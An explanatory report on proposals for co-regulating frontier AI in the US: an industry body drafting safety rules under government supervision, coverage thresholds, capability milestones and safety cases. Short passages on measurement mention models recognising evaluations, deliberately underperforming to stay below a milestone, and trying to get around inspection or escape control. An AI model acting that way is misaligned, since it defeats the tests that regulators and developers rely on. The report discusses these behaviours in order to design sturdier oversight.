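# AI safety rules proposed by developers, drafted by industry bodies and supervised by government

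## What the proposal is and why it is made

Co-regulation of frontier AI is a proposal under which the companies that build the most capable AI systems write detailed safety rules for them, and a public authority approves those rules and backs them with law. In the fullest version, a developer must propose safety rules each time its models reach a new level of capability. An industry body, which every such developer must join, turns the proposals into common rules. A government supervisor then approves the common rules, rejects them or replaces them with its own. A simpler version came under active debate in the United States in 2026, when Google, the head of its AI laboratory and the Treasury Secretary all backed a body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organization that regulates US stockbrokers.

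Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model and finds that it can guide a person with no laboratory training through making a dangerous virus. The developer must then file a proposal by a fixed date. The proposal sets out the tests behind the finding, the filters and customer checks the developer intends to use, its plan for preventing theft of the model's files, and its reasons for believing these measures are enough. The industry body's staff compare the proposal with what other developers have learned and draft a single rule for all models with that ability. The government supervisor then judges the draft against the level of safety that the law requires. If its testers can get past the filters in an afternoon, it returns the draft with a deadline for revision. If the next draft is no better, the supervisor writes the rule itself. A rule that government imposes because industry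 has proposed no rule, or only an inadequate one, is called a backstop rule.

### Who holds the pen

Under self-regulation, companies write their own rules and no outsider can compel them to keep their promises. Frontier AI developed this way. Most leading developers publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company watches for and what it will do when they appear. Some US states now require the document, but the company still decides most of what goes into it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) called industry self-regulation an important first step but unlikely to be enough without government. The paper's 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

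Under direct regulation, a government agency writes the rules, inspects companies and punishes violations. It may consult industry closely, but it has the final say on the rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants such a system. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that the federal government set binding safety standards and develop them in cycles, drawing on the best industry practice. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also leaned towards direct regulation. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the company's plan would let government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests, in the style of the Federal Aviation Administration.

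Co-regulation lies between self-regulation and direct government regulation: industry drafts the rules, and government can veto them. It usually works through a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for its industry under a government agency. FINRA is an SRO under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the US electricity grid has one too. Despite the name, companies cannot opt out, and the rules carry the force of law. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) distinguish high-level principles, such as a requirement that frontier systems be safe and secure, from specific rules, such as a requirement to test for dangerous capabilities by a set protocol. Under co-regulation, a legislature can enact the principle and leave the protocol to industry, subject to approval.

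A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Anderljung and colleagues define frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The word "could" is important because many of the precautions they recommend have to start before anyone knows what a new model can do. Frontier developers are harder to define in law, and the 2026 proposals set the boundary in different places.

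A capability milestone is a defined level of model ability at which new rules must be written. It resembles what *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls a capability threshold, a level set in advance at which a model needs extra safety measures. Capability is only a rough proxy for risk, since a model that helps chemists find medicines may also help a terrorist find toxins. Even so, three developers had published such thresholds by mid-2024. A forum essay, *Safety Standards*, divides any such standard into a triggering condition and the obligations that follow. Those obligations are usually written in advance, but reaching a capability milestone creates an obligation to write them.

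### Braithwaite's model and the ladder of sanctions

The idea of making companies write their own law is more than forty years old. In *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite asked how governments could control corporate crime when they would never have enough inspectors. He drew on interviews with over 200 senior executives in fifty transnational companies and rejected both usual answers, arguing that detailed government rules brought delay and red tape and stifled innovation, and that trusting companies to regulate themselves was naive.

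Under Braithwaite's alternative, government compels each company to write rules for its own circumstances. An agency approves the rules or sends them back as too weak, and citizens' groups can comment before it decides. The company then polices itself through an internal compliance group. The group's director must tell the agency whenever management overrules the group, and failing to do so is a crime. Government inspectors mostly check that the group is independent and tough. Once the agency has approved the rules, any breach of them is punishable by law. The legislature sets a minimum standard. In coal mining, for example, he suggested it could direct the agency to run its approvals so as to halve death and injury rates by a certain year.

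He used company accounts to show why this might work better than the alternatives. Most countries required accounts to be "true and fair", but prosecutions under that standard failed because a defendant could always find an eminent accountant to endorse its accounts. A detailed national code would have been enforceable but would not have suited businesses as different as banks, manufacturers and corner shops. If each company wrote its own accounting rules and an agency ratified them, the rules could be both precise and suited to the business, and a breach would be easy to prove.

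Braithwaite also considered what should happen when a new danger appears, such as the discovery that an industrial chemical causes cancer. Under ordinary regulation, years pass while every affected industry objects to the draft. Under his model, all companies would have to write new, stricter rules immediately. Some would write weak rules, and the agency would negotiate with them at length, but the willing majority would already be following their own. This is the closest precedent for a duty to propose rules at each capability milestone.

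Unlike the AI proposal, Braithwaite's scheme has no industry body and no common rules, and his argument about speed depends on that. An agency can let one company change its rules quickly because the change sets no precedent for others. When an industry body turns proposals into a rule for everyone, changes again draw objections and set precedents. This will be less of a problem in a field with perhaps a dozen frontier developers than in one with thousands of factories, but Braithwaite's argument does not by itself show that the AI version would be fast.

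Ten years later Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, set the model within a wider theory of when regulators should be gentle and when harsh. Their best-known device is the enforcement pyramid, a series of increasingly severe sanctions that starts with persuasion and moves through a warning letter, civil fines, criminal prosecution and the temporary suspension of a license to its permanent loss. Having many levels makes the regulator's threats credible. A regulator whose only sanction is to take a television station off the air can almost never use it, and the station knows this. An AI supervisor would be in the same position if its only sanction were to shut down a model that thousands of businesses relied on. The penalties also have to rise over time, because a company that faces the same fine next year as today benefits from stalling.

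Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a second ladder for whole industries. It runs from self-regulation through enforced self-regulation to command regulation, in which government writes the rules. At the top, government also has no discretion over whether to punish violations. An industry keeps writing its own rules for as long as it does so well. Their evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. A study of 96 Australian agencies found a cluster that had enormous powers, such as closing a business or halting production on an oil rig, but hardly ever used them. Ayres and Braithwaite call these agencies "benign big guns". The pattern fits the theory, but such agencies may also rarely use their powers because they have stopped looking for violations.

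### Four reasons, and how far each one goes

The current American case for an AI body like FINRA owes most to Mark Thomas's article *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, published in April 2026, when he was a Harvard law student. Thomas gives four reasons: cautious companies lose out to competitors, companies hold the knowledge that regulators need, the technology changes faster than law, and some of the harm could never be undone. These are all reasons to regulate, but it is less clear that they are reasons for industry to draft the rules, since a government regulator with enough money and power might do as well.

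Competition discourages careful testing, because a developer that tests for longer releases later, loses customers and may lose the investors who pay for its next model. Thomas points to Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee on the ground that unilateral promises made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", and to OpenAI, which cut the time it spent on testing before release. A binding rule for all developers would solve this problem. An industry body with compulsory membership could impose one, but so could a government agency, which would not need the antitrust exemption that rivals need before they can safely agree on standards together. Competition is therefore a strong argument against voluntary self-regulation, but it does not help decide between co-regulation and direct regulation.

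Competitive pressure would also affect the drafting, because each company would prefer rules that burden it little. Thomas (2026) answers this concern in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, published in July, by observing that each rule burdens some developers more than others, so some company will always gain from strict enforcement of a given standard. That may hold for rules that affect companies unevenly, but a longer wait before every release would burden all the members and give them a shared interest in keeping the rule weak.

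Industry's knowledge is a stronger reason to let it draft the rules. Regulators need details of training data, training methods and safety tests, and much of this is either secret or unwritten and known only to the people who do the work. Braithwaite gives some old figures on what insiders can add. The securities dealers' association that later became part of FINRA inspected 45 percent of its members in 1968, while the SEC inspected only 5.5 percent of the dealers outside the association in 1969. One American drug company sent three inspectors to its Australian subsidiary twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew about the visit in advance.

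These figures measure inspection rather than rule-writing, and they largely reflect funding. Much of the gap would close if a government agency could pay roughly $1 million a year, which Thomas takes as the benchmark for a high-quality AI engineer. A legal power to demand documents would give the agency access to developers' secrets. It would still lack the practical sense of someone who was working on the model last month, but it could borrow that person for its technical committees, just as an industry body would.

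Braithwaite warned that companies with more ability to regulate themselves do not necessarily have more will to do it. Critics of the FINRA model make the same point. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts that developers' expertise should inform federal rules, but insists that those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write them. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, would let industry pay for shared testing tools but keep all industry money out of the process that defines "safe". The objection separates proposing rules from settling their text, two jobs that the comparison with FINRA combines. The developer that built a model knows it best, which is a good reason to require that developer to make the first proposal but a weaker reason to let a committee of developers decide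 the final wording.

To illustrate the need for speed, Thomas says that a framework fitted to OpenAI's GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) can put small changes into effect at once and leave the agency a period in which to reverse them, whereas a federal agency must usually publish a draft and take comments before it acts. But Congress can change that procedure, and industry moves quickly only when it wants to. Thomas concedes that an SRO under no pressure does best to write one set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stop. The argument from speed therefore holds only if something makes industry keep revising its rules, which a duty to propose rules at each milestone could do.

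The last reason is that some harm is irreversible. A court that assigns blame after a catastrophe acts too late, and the developer at fault would be unable to pay the damages. Preventing such harm requires tests before release and a power to stop a model that fails them, but this has no bearing on who writes the tests. Anthropic's plan for a government veto addresses the danger at least as well as an SRO does. If anything, the danger is a reason not to let the industry write the rules. Braithwaite accepted that some of the companies' own methods would turn out worse than the ones they replaced, and relied on regulatory vigilance and damages for victims to limit the harm, but damages cannot remedy an engineered pandemic. The ladder of sanctions has a similar weakness because it works by giving offenders a second chance. If a developer releases a very dangerous model, the supervisor cannot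 start with the mildest sanction.

Thomas concedes in the July article that Congress could, in theory, give a direct regulator each of the SRO's advantages: pay above the civil-service scale, funding from industry, freedom from the usual rulemaking timetable, and industry experts on its technical committees. In practice, he argues, Congress has repeatedly given these features to SROs but never to a direct regulator. That is slightly overstated, because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is funded by fees from those banks and sets its own pay, though it pays far less than $1 million per person. Christopher Covino, writing for CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, had made a similar argument after the CrowdStrike software outage of 2024. He proposed an AI body like the one that writes reliability rules for the electricity grid, largely because he thought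 Congress would not approve a traditional regulator.

Two other arguments specifically favor a private drafting body. Braithwaite held that people follow rules better when they have helped write them, and cited organizational research in support, but admitted that this commitment fades when the agency rejects the company's version. Thomas adds that a private board is better protected from politics than any agency, now that the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. Neither argument removes the need for government supervision. Graham Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, allows SROs a narrow role but denies that they can replace public oversight. There is a case for choosing industry drafting over a well-funded agency, but it is weaker than the four reasons suggest, and much of it depends on a guess about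 what Congress will pass.

### The proposals of 2026

In an April article, Thomas asks Congress to create a supervising agency and require every company above certain thresholds to join a self-regulatory organization (SRO). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that then included every major developer except Elon Musk's xAI, would become the SRO. In the July version, independent governors would hold a majority on the SRO's board, and the supervising agency would be built from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests advanced models.

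Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposes an industry body called a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO). Each developer would publish and follow its own safety framework, and outside auditors would carry out a yearly procedural audit, which checks only whether the company followed its framework. Substantive audits, which assess whether the result is safe enough, would begin after the FARO had adopted standards.

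In July, Demis Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* called for a standards body overseen by the federal government and funded mostly by industry. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, but his plan emphasizes testing more than Google's does. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them to enter the US market.

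Within days, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC (the story ran in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). It remained unclear what tests the regulator would use, who would fund it and what the SEC would do.

None of this is law. A draft executive order circulated inside the administration but went no further, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that by September the three companies were working on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea. In early December the government and the leading developers set the first deadlines under a separate, nonbinding accord, according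 to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

The proposals differ in what they would require as models improve.

| Proposal | Who writes the rules | What happens as models advance |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas, April | Industry body, with agency approval | A test score above a set threshold brings extra tests before release; the body updates its rules |
| Thomas, July | Industry body, with agency approval | The supervisor can order a rule proposal by a deadline and impose its own rule if the answer is inadequate |
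| Google | Each developer at first, the FARO later | The developer attests, before each materially new model, that it has followed its framework |
| Hassabis | Standards body | The body replaces outdated tests, perhaps every quarter |
| Treasury plan | Industry has a larger say; details unsettled | Unknown |

Google's and Hassabis's proposals and both of Thomas's articles allow for updates to the rules. None of them requires a developer to submit a new proposal when its models reach a milestone, and nothing public about the Treasury plan suggests that it would. Thomas's July version comes closest, but its process starts only when the supervisor notices that the rules are out of date. Under Google's plan, a developer defines its risk tiers and safeguards in advance, so when a model reaches a higher tier, the developer applies safeguards that it has already chosen and that no public authority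 had to approve.

The duty itself comes from Braithwaite, who demanded that every company write stricter rules as soon as a new threat comes to light. The Future of Life Institute (2023), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, proposed something similar based on AI capability, in which a national authority would approve the developer's safety plan in advance for systems with the potential for major harm. That scheme has no industry body, so one company's plan would not become a rule for the rest. The three-party design combines Braithwaite's duty with Thomas's deadline and backstop power. The developer's own test results then start the process, so the design depends heavily on how the law defines a milestone and on whether the company measures its models honestly.

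## Who is covered and what counts as a milestone

A law on this model needs two thresholds. A coverage threshold determines which companies have duties, and a capability milestone determines when those companies must start a new round of rule-writing. Several of the 2026 proposals would eventually use a capability test for coverage as well. That is probably a mistake, because a company could avoid those duties by not testing for the capability.

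### Computing power, company size or test scores

The most common test for coverage is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and the usual threshold is 10^26. Thomas says only a handful of models on the market exceed it, and would make it the membership test for now. Google would also start with this threshold, but wants the industry body or the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, to replace it promptly with a capability standard. Under that standard, coverage would depend on whether a model can meaningfully help with a cyberattack or give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

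Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use, so duties to test and secure a model can apply while its abilities are still unknown. But computing power has become a poor measure of danger. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives an example from September 2024, when California's governor vetoed a bill based on a threshold of 10^26 operations. OpenAI's new model at the time, o1, owed its gains to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and to extra time spent reasoning before each answer. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly fell below the threshold.

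How to count the computing power used to train a model is open to dispute. Developers restart failed training runs from a saved copy, train models on text generated by other models, and may soon sell models that keep learning after release. A statute has to settle which of these operations count. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, adds a developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run but does not mention the computing power used to generate training text.

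As computing gets cheaper, a fixed computing threshold also starts to cover companies that are nowhere near the frontier, and as algorithms improve, it can miss dangerous models trained with less computing power. A regulator therefore needs to be able to raise or lower it. Under the House bill, the responsible Commerce Department official may only raise it, even though the bill's stated aim is to cover every developer whose activities present catastrophic risk. If someone found a way to train a dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, the official would have to ask Congress to lower the threshold. An earlier bill was stricter still. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

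Ball and Ramakrishnan would decide coverage by company instead of by model. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. The list of companies with that much to spend changes far more slowly than the list of leading models, and a regulator without much technical staff can track it. A company test also covers dangers that do not come from any one model, such as the theft of a training secret, sabotage by an employee, or hundreds of small models working together.

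Companies might try to avoid the rules by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labor law already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier, this would be obvious. They take more seriously the possibility that a small company could one day build something dangerous on a small budget. They admit they have no very good answer for risky systems behind the frontier.

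Thomas, by contrast, wants the test to include start-ups developing new models, so that they have a say in the rules. He argues that the cost of taking part is trivial compared with that of frontier-scale computing. Tiers could address both concerns. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the House bill requires every developer above the 10^26 compute threshold to publish a report on each new model. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. One with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also retain a licensed outside assessor. An industry body could likewise give every developer above the compute threshold a vote but require only its larger members to propose rules.

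Hassabis would use capability from the start. A model would count as frontier-class if it reached set scores on a group of benchmarks, or standardized tests, and its developer would then become a "Frontier Lab". Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. Capability is much closer than size or computing power to what the law is meant to address, but Ball and Ramakrishnan explain why it is a poor way to decide who is covered. Dangerous abilities tend to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and experts still disagree about which ones matter. A developer that is regulated only if it finds such an ability has a strong reason not to look for one. If coverage depends on size or computing power instead, the developer has to run the tests no matter what they show.

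| Proposal | Starting test for coverage | Who changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 10^26 operations | NIST or the industry body |
| Thomas | 10^26 operations | Supervisor, with advice from the industry body |
| Hassabis | Benchmark scores | Standards body |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | $1 billion a year in research spending (illustrative) | Policymakers |
| ARI | 10^26 operations and $100 million a year in training costs | Regulator, on a fixed cycle |
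| House bill | 10^26 operations, with higher tiers by revenue and spending | Commerce official, upward only |

Anthropic (2026) sets the compute threshold ten times lower, at 10^25, and also requires either $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in research spending. The lower threshold helps cover models trained with more efficient methods, and the financial test exempts small companies. A government agency would review both at least once a year. This seems the best starting point among the published versions, although it still misses a small company with a dangerous model.

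### Why the supervisor should set the boundary

Whoever sets the boundary decides which companies bear the costs and which ones vote. Thomas would have the supervisor set it, because established members would have an interest in drawing it to suit themselves. They could set it low, so that start-ups faced compliance costs meant for much larger companies, or high, so that a growing competitor had no vote on rules it would soon have to follow. Google leaves open whether NIST or the industry body would write the lasting standard, and Hassabis gives the choice to the standards body, even though he expects the Frontier Lab label to carry "significant prestige". The members' engineers will often know that a test is out of date before any official does, but they can pass that on as advice. Thomas would also let the supervisor designate individual companies that had clearly organized their business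 to avoid the rules.

The same reasoning applies to milestones. If members could define the ability that triggers a new round of rule-writing, they could delay that round by setting the threshold slightly above what their models can already do.

Government control risks secrecy, as the current federal arrangement shows. Under the executive order of June 2026, published in the Federal Register (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber abilities. The threshold is also classified, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that companies wanted to know early whether models still in development would fall under it. The voluntary review framework that followed covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does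 not clearly define either term, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Critics quoted by Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, warned that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. It makes sense to keep test questions secret, because they soon become useless once published, but a supervisor could publish a description of the ability being tested without giving the questions away.

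### How to write a milestone

A milestone needs a description of an ability and a test for it. Developers' safety frameworks already contain descriptions of this kind. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reached the "high" level in biology if it gave meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. In cybersecurity, it had to be able to automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit serious software flaws automatically. In AI research, it had to be worth as much to every OpenAI researcher as a very capable mid-career engineering assistant, measured against how those researchers worked in 2024. The baselines matter because, without one, a search engine might meet the biology description.

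Cybersecurity is the easiest of these areas to test because a computer can check whether the model broke into the practice network. A good test also varies how well the target is defended, since breaking into an unpatched machine is little evidence that a model could break into a bank's systems.

Nobody can directly test whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon, so developers rely on substitutes such as exams on laboratory problems and trials that compare people who have the model with people who do not. Anthropic ran such a trial before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic could not tell whether the model had crossed the company's threshold for stricter safeguards, but it applied them because it could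 no longer rule that out.

That is a good precedent for the legal wording. If a duty arises only when a developer confirms a dangerous ability, it doesn't apply while the evidence is uncertain, so developers benefit from weak testing. Weak testing would instead make the duty apply sooner if it arose when the developer could no longer show that the ability is absent.

A one-time test is less suited to measuring automated AI research, because the effect appears gradually in how fast a company works. ARI would have developers file confidential figures on this automation with the government every quarter and report any material change within four business days. A milestone could be a level of automation reported in those filings, which a developer could reach without a new model.

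The milestones also have to be the same for every developer, because an industry body cannot write one rule for a level of ability that its members define differently. Under the House bill, each large developer instead identifies its own risk thresholds, subject to federal minimum requirements for the framework as a whole. That may be enough when each company follows its own framework.

### Where the measurements fail

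Once the leading models answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, the benchmark is saturated and cannot measure further progress. Hassabis's plan to replace tests regularly would help. He would eventually have the standards body write its own "held-out" tests, which developers never see, to stop them from tuning their models to the questions. Secret tests also guard against a company that would train its model to fail expected questions to stay below a milestone. But a score on a new test does not mean the same as a score on the old one, so the law should keep the description of the ability fixed while the tests change.

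Many benchmarks are also poorly made. Of a batch that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, assessed in verdicts published in October, one was graded "verified", three were flawed and four came with too little information to judge (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). These benchmarks were not written for a regulator, but a supervisor that chose from existing benchmarks could easily end up with a bad one.

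Tests can miss some of a model's abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the same model performs better on many tasks when it has more time to reason, and that developers improve performance further by connecting models to other software or running many at once. A result therefore depends on how hard the tester tried. A tester with a small budget and no tools may report that a model cannot do something, when a determined attacker will get it to do that within a week of release. A milestone should specify the amount of computing power, the tools and the number of attempts for each test, and the supervisor should revise these as attackers' resources grow.

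A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during evaluations that it thought it was being tested. This matters more when testing whether a model would deceive its developer or escape control than when testing a skill, where a correct answer proves the ability, though a model could also hide a skill by deliberately underperforming. More realistic tests and records of the model's behavior in ordinary use help, but no milestone should depend on a model's good behavior in a single test.

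The last gap is that a test tied to release comes too late, because developers use their best models internally before they sell them, sometimes to build the next model. ARI says there is already evidence that models used only inside a company can reach dangerous thresholds before the public has access to them, so its plan counts internal use as deployment. Thomas would make internal models pass safety tests too, and Anthropic's six-monthly risk reports would cover any internal model substantially riskier than those on sale. Under the White House framework, by contrast, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, Axios reported. The company would have to limit its own employees' access to the model during the 30-day review, but by then they may have been using it for months. Milestone tests should take place at fixed intervals during training and before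 any wide internal use.

### How often duties would fall due

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, allows a rough estimate of the rule-writing workload. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, if the law placed a milestone at every 7 points, a new round of rule-writing would begin about every six months. The 7-point spacing is only an illustration. None of the proposals contains it, and models do not suddenly become dangerous at a particular score.

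If each round included one 30-day review before release, as Hassabis and the White House have in mind, about five months would remain for the proposal, the common draft and the supervisor's decision. That looks demanding but possible. With a milestone every 2 points, there would be seven rounds a year, 52 days apart. With a milestone every 1 point or slightly more, each review would start as the last one ended. Ordinary rulemaking is too slow even for six-month rounds. Under the House bill, a change to the coverage thresholds takes effect at least 180 days after publication, which is a full round, and the official has to review the thresholds only once every two years, or every four rounds.

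Progress is also less steady than the average suggests. If the milestones had been 140 and 147, OpenAI's o1 would have passed the first in December 2024 with a score of 142.7, and its o3 would have passed the second in April 2025 with 147.1. The next round would then have begun after four months instead of six. But Epoch's 90 percent confidence interval for o3 ran from 145.3 to 148.5, so OpenAI could have argued that o3 had not reached 147. It could perhaps also have argued that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached it first, since that model came out about two weeks earlier and the interval around its score of 144.6 extended to 147.3.

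A general index makes a poor legal trigger partly because of statistical noise, but also because its overall score blends abilities that carry very different risks. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the index's mathematics version but trailed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. Progress in mathematics alone could start a round of rules on biological weapons, while a model could become much better at breaking into computers without its overall score changing much. Scores also change after publication. Lee lists Fable 5.1 at 164 overall, and Mantell and Stewart later put it at 166, a difference equal to about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate. Finally, a high score doesn't guarantee practical skill. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra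 at real work?*, found that the two models at the top of the index both fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee on real tasks.

A supervisor could still order new tests in every area whenever the best score on the index jumped. The duty to propose rules should depend on the results of those tests. Because biology, cybersecurity and AI research will advance at different rates, the rounds would be less regular than two a year, and some would overlap.

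### Foreign and open-weight models

An American industry body has little power over a developer in Beijing. Thomas would make foreign companies follow its rules without giving them a vote or a seat on the board. He points out that foreign nationals cannot get the security clearances needed for the most sensitive tests, and that Congress would never let a Chinese company vote on American rules. For closed models, which users reach only through a company's servers, the law could forbid cloud providers, resellers and businesses from offering a foreign model until the industry body had certified the version sold in the United States. Thomas accepts that individuals would get around this, but business use makes up most of the volume and much of the risk. In the longer run, Google hopes for reciprocity, under which other governments would accept models that the American body had verified.

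Open-weight models are harder to regulate because anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. The federal review framework leaves them out and, Axios reported, expressly disclaims any restriction on them after release. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported a day later that officials were considering extending the framework to them. Hassabis's framework could apply to any frontier-class model, open or closed. The House bill usefully counts the release of a model's weights as a substantial modification when the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, so the check comes before release, while it can still help.

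Thomas would put the burden on American businesses that deploy open-weight models, since the foreign developers have no reason to cooperate. The supervisor would keep a register of approved models, tested at public expense, and businesses could deploy only those. Each business would have to attest, under penalty, that it had not fine-tuned the model to weaken its safeguards or make it more dangerous. These businesses would answer directly to the supervisor and have no part in the industry body, so for this share of the market Thomas's plan amounts to direct regulation. It would probably work well for banks and hospitals, but it would not stop a criminal who downloads a model at home.

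How much this leak matters depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Mantell and Stewart report that in cybersecurity, the best open-weight model scores about the same as the top closed models from six or seven months earlier. On the illustrative calendar, that means open models would reach each milestone at about the time closed models reached the next. A rule that bound only closed models would then delay a dangerous ability by roughly half a year. That delay would still be useful if software companies and hospitals used it to repair their defenses. Ball and Ramakrishnan think heavy spending on such defenses would be amply justified once dangerous abilities spread beyond the frontier.

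## What a developer must propose at a milestone

A proposal filed at a milestone would set out the ability the model has reached and the evidence for it, the harm that ability makes possible, the safeguards the developer will use, the test those safeguards must pass, the risk that remains, and the conditions for stopping or withdrawing the model. The leading developers already write much of this down, but they currently decide for themselves whether it is good enough.

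### The safety case

A proposal like this is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts from one main claim and divides it into smaller claims that a reviewer can check. For example, the developer of the model that can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus might claim that releasing the model would not significantly raise the chance of an attack. That is true only if users cannot get past the filters, thieves cannot copy the model's files and run them without filters, and the company notices and repairs failures before anyone can exploit them. If the evidence for any of these is weak, the main claim fails.

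The best-known use of safety cases is in British offshore oil. In July 1988 workers on Piper Alpha, a platform in the North Sea, restarted a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its safety valve. Gas leaked and exploded, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that each operator should have to argue that its own platform is safe, and regulations followed in 1992. An operator must identify every hazard that could cause a major accident and show that it has made the risks as low as reasonably practicable. It cannot run the platform until the Health and Safety Executive, the government's safety inspectorate, accepts the case.

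Britain has had no offshore disaster on that scale since. Safety cases may not deserve all the credit, because the same reforms took oversight away from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production. A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for decades. An AI developer whose earlier models did no great harm could easily make the same mistake.

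AI developers also have a harder case to make than oil companies. An oil company has long records of how often its valves fail, while an AI developer lacks such records and its model might try to get around the inspection. A developer can argue that a model below the milestone is not capable enough to be dangerous, but once the model reaches it, the developer has to show that its safeguards are adequate.

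Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires staff to write a safety case when a model reaches a critical capability level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways harm could happen, matches each one to safeguards, and assesses how well they work and what risk remains. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to a Risk Report every three to six months, with a public version that omits sensitive details.

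| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| First biology threshold | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using a weapon of catastrophic potential | Meaningful help to a novice in creating a known threat | Help to people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
| Standard for safeguards | A strong argument that small teams are not significantly more likely to cause catastrophe; the company expects to meet this but gives no guarantee | They "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Remaining risk is at an "acceptable level" |
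| Who decides | Chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
| If rivals are less careful | No promise to meet the industry-wide standard alone | May lower safeguards, under conditions | Counts rivals' weaker safeguards as a reason its own release adds little risk |

None of the three gives a number for acceptable risk. Anthropic has gone furthest in inviting outside criticism, but its policy requires an external review only when the trust that helps govern the company asks for one, or when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has largely automated AI research. A model that had reached only the biology threshold could go without an external review.

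### From the ability to the safeguards

In 2026, OpenAI published something close to a full proposal, covering a model with dangerous cyber skills. On August 7, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached "Critical", the higher of OpenAI's two levels. *Path to Astra* (2026) followed on September 1 with the evidence that the model had reached that level.

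Astra had scored 100 percent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the test had leaked into the model's training data, so it built a new one from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While taking the new test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions led by human experts, it then broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer running it. This sequence is a good pattern for the evidence in a proposal, because each step answers an obvious objection to the one before.

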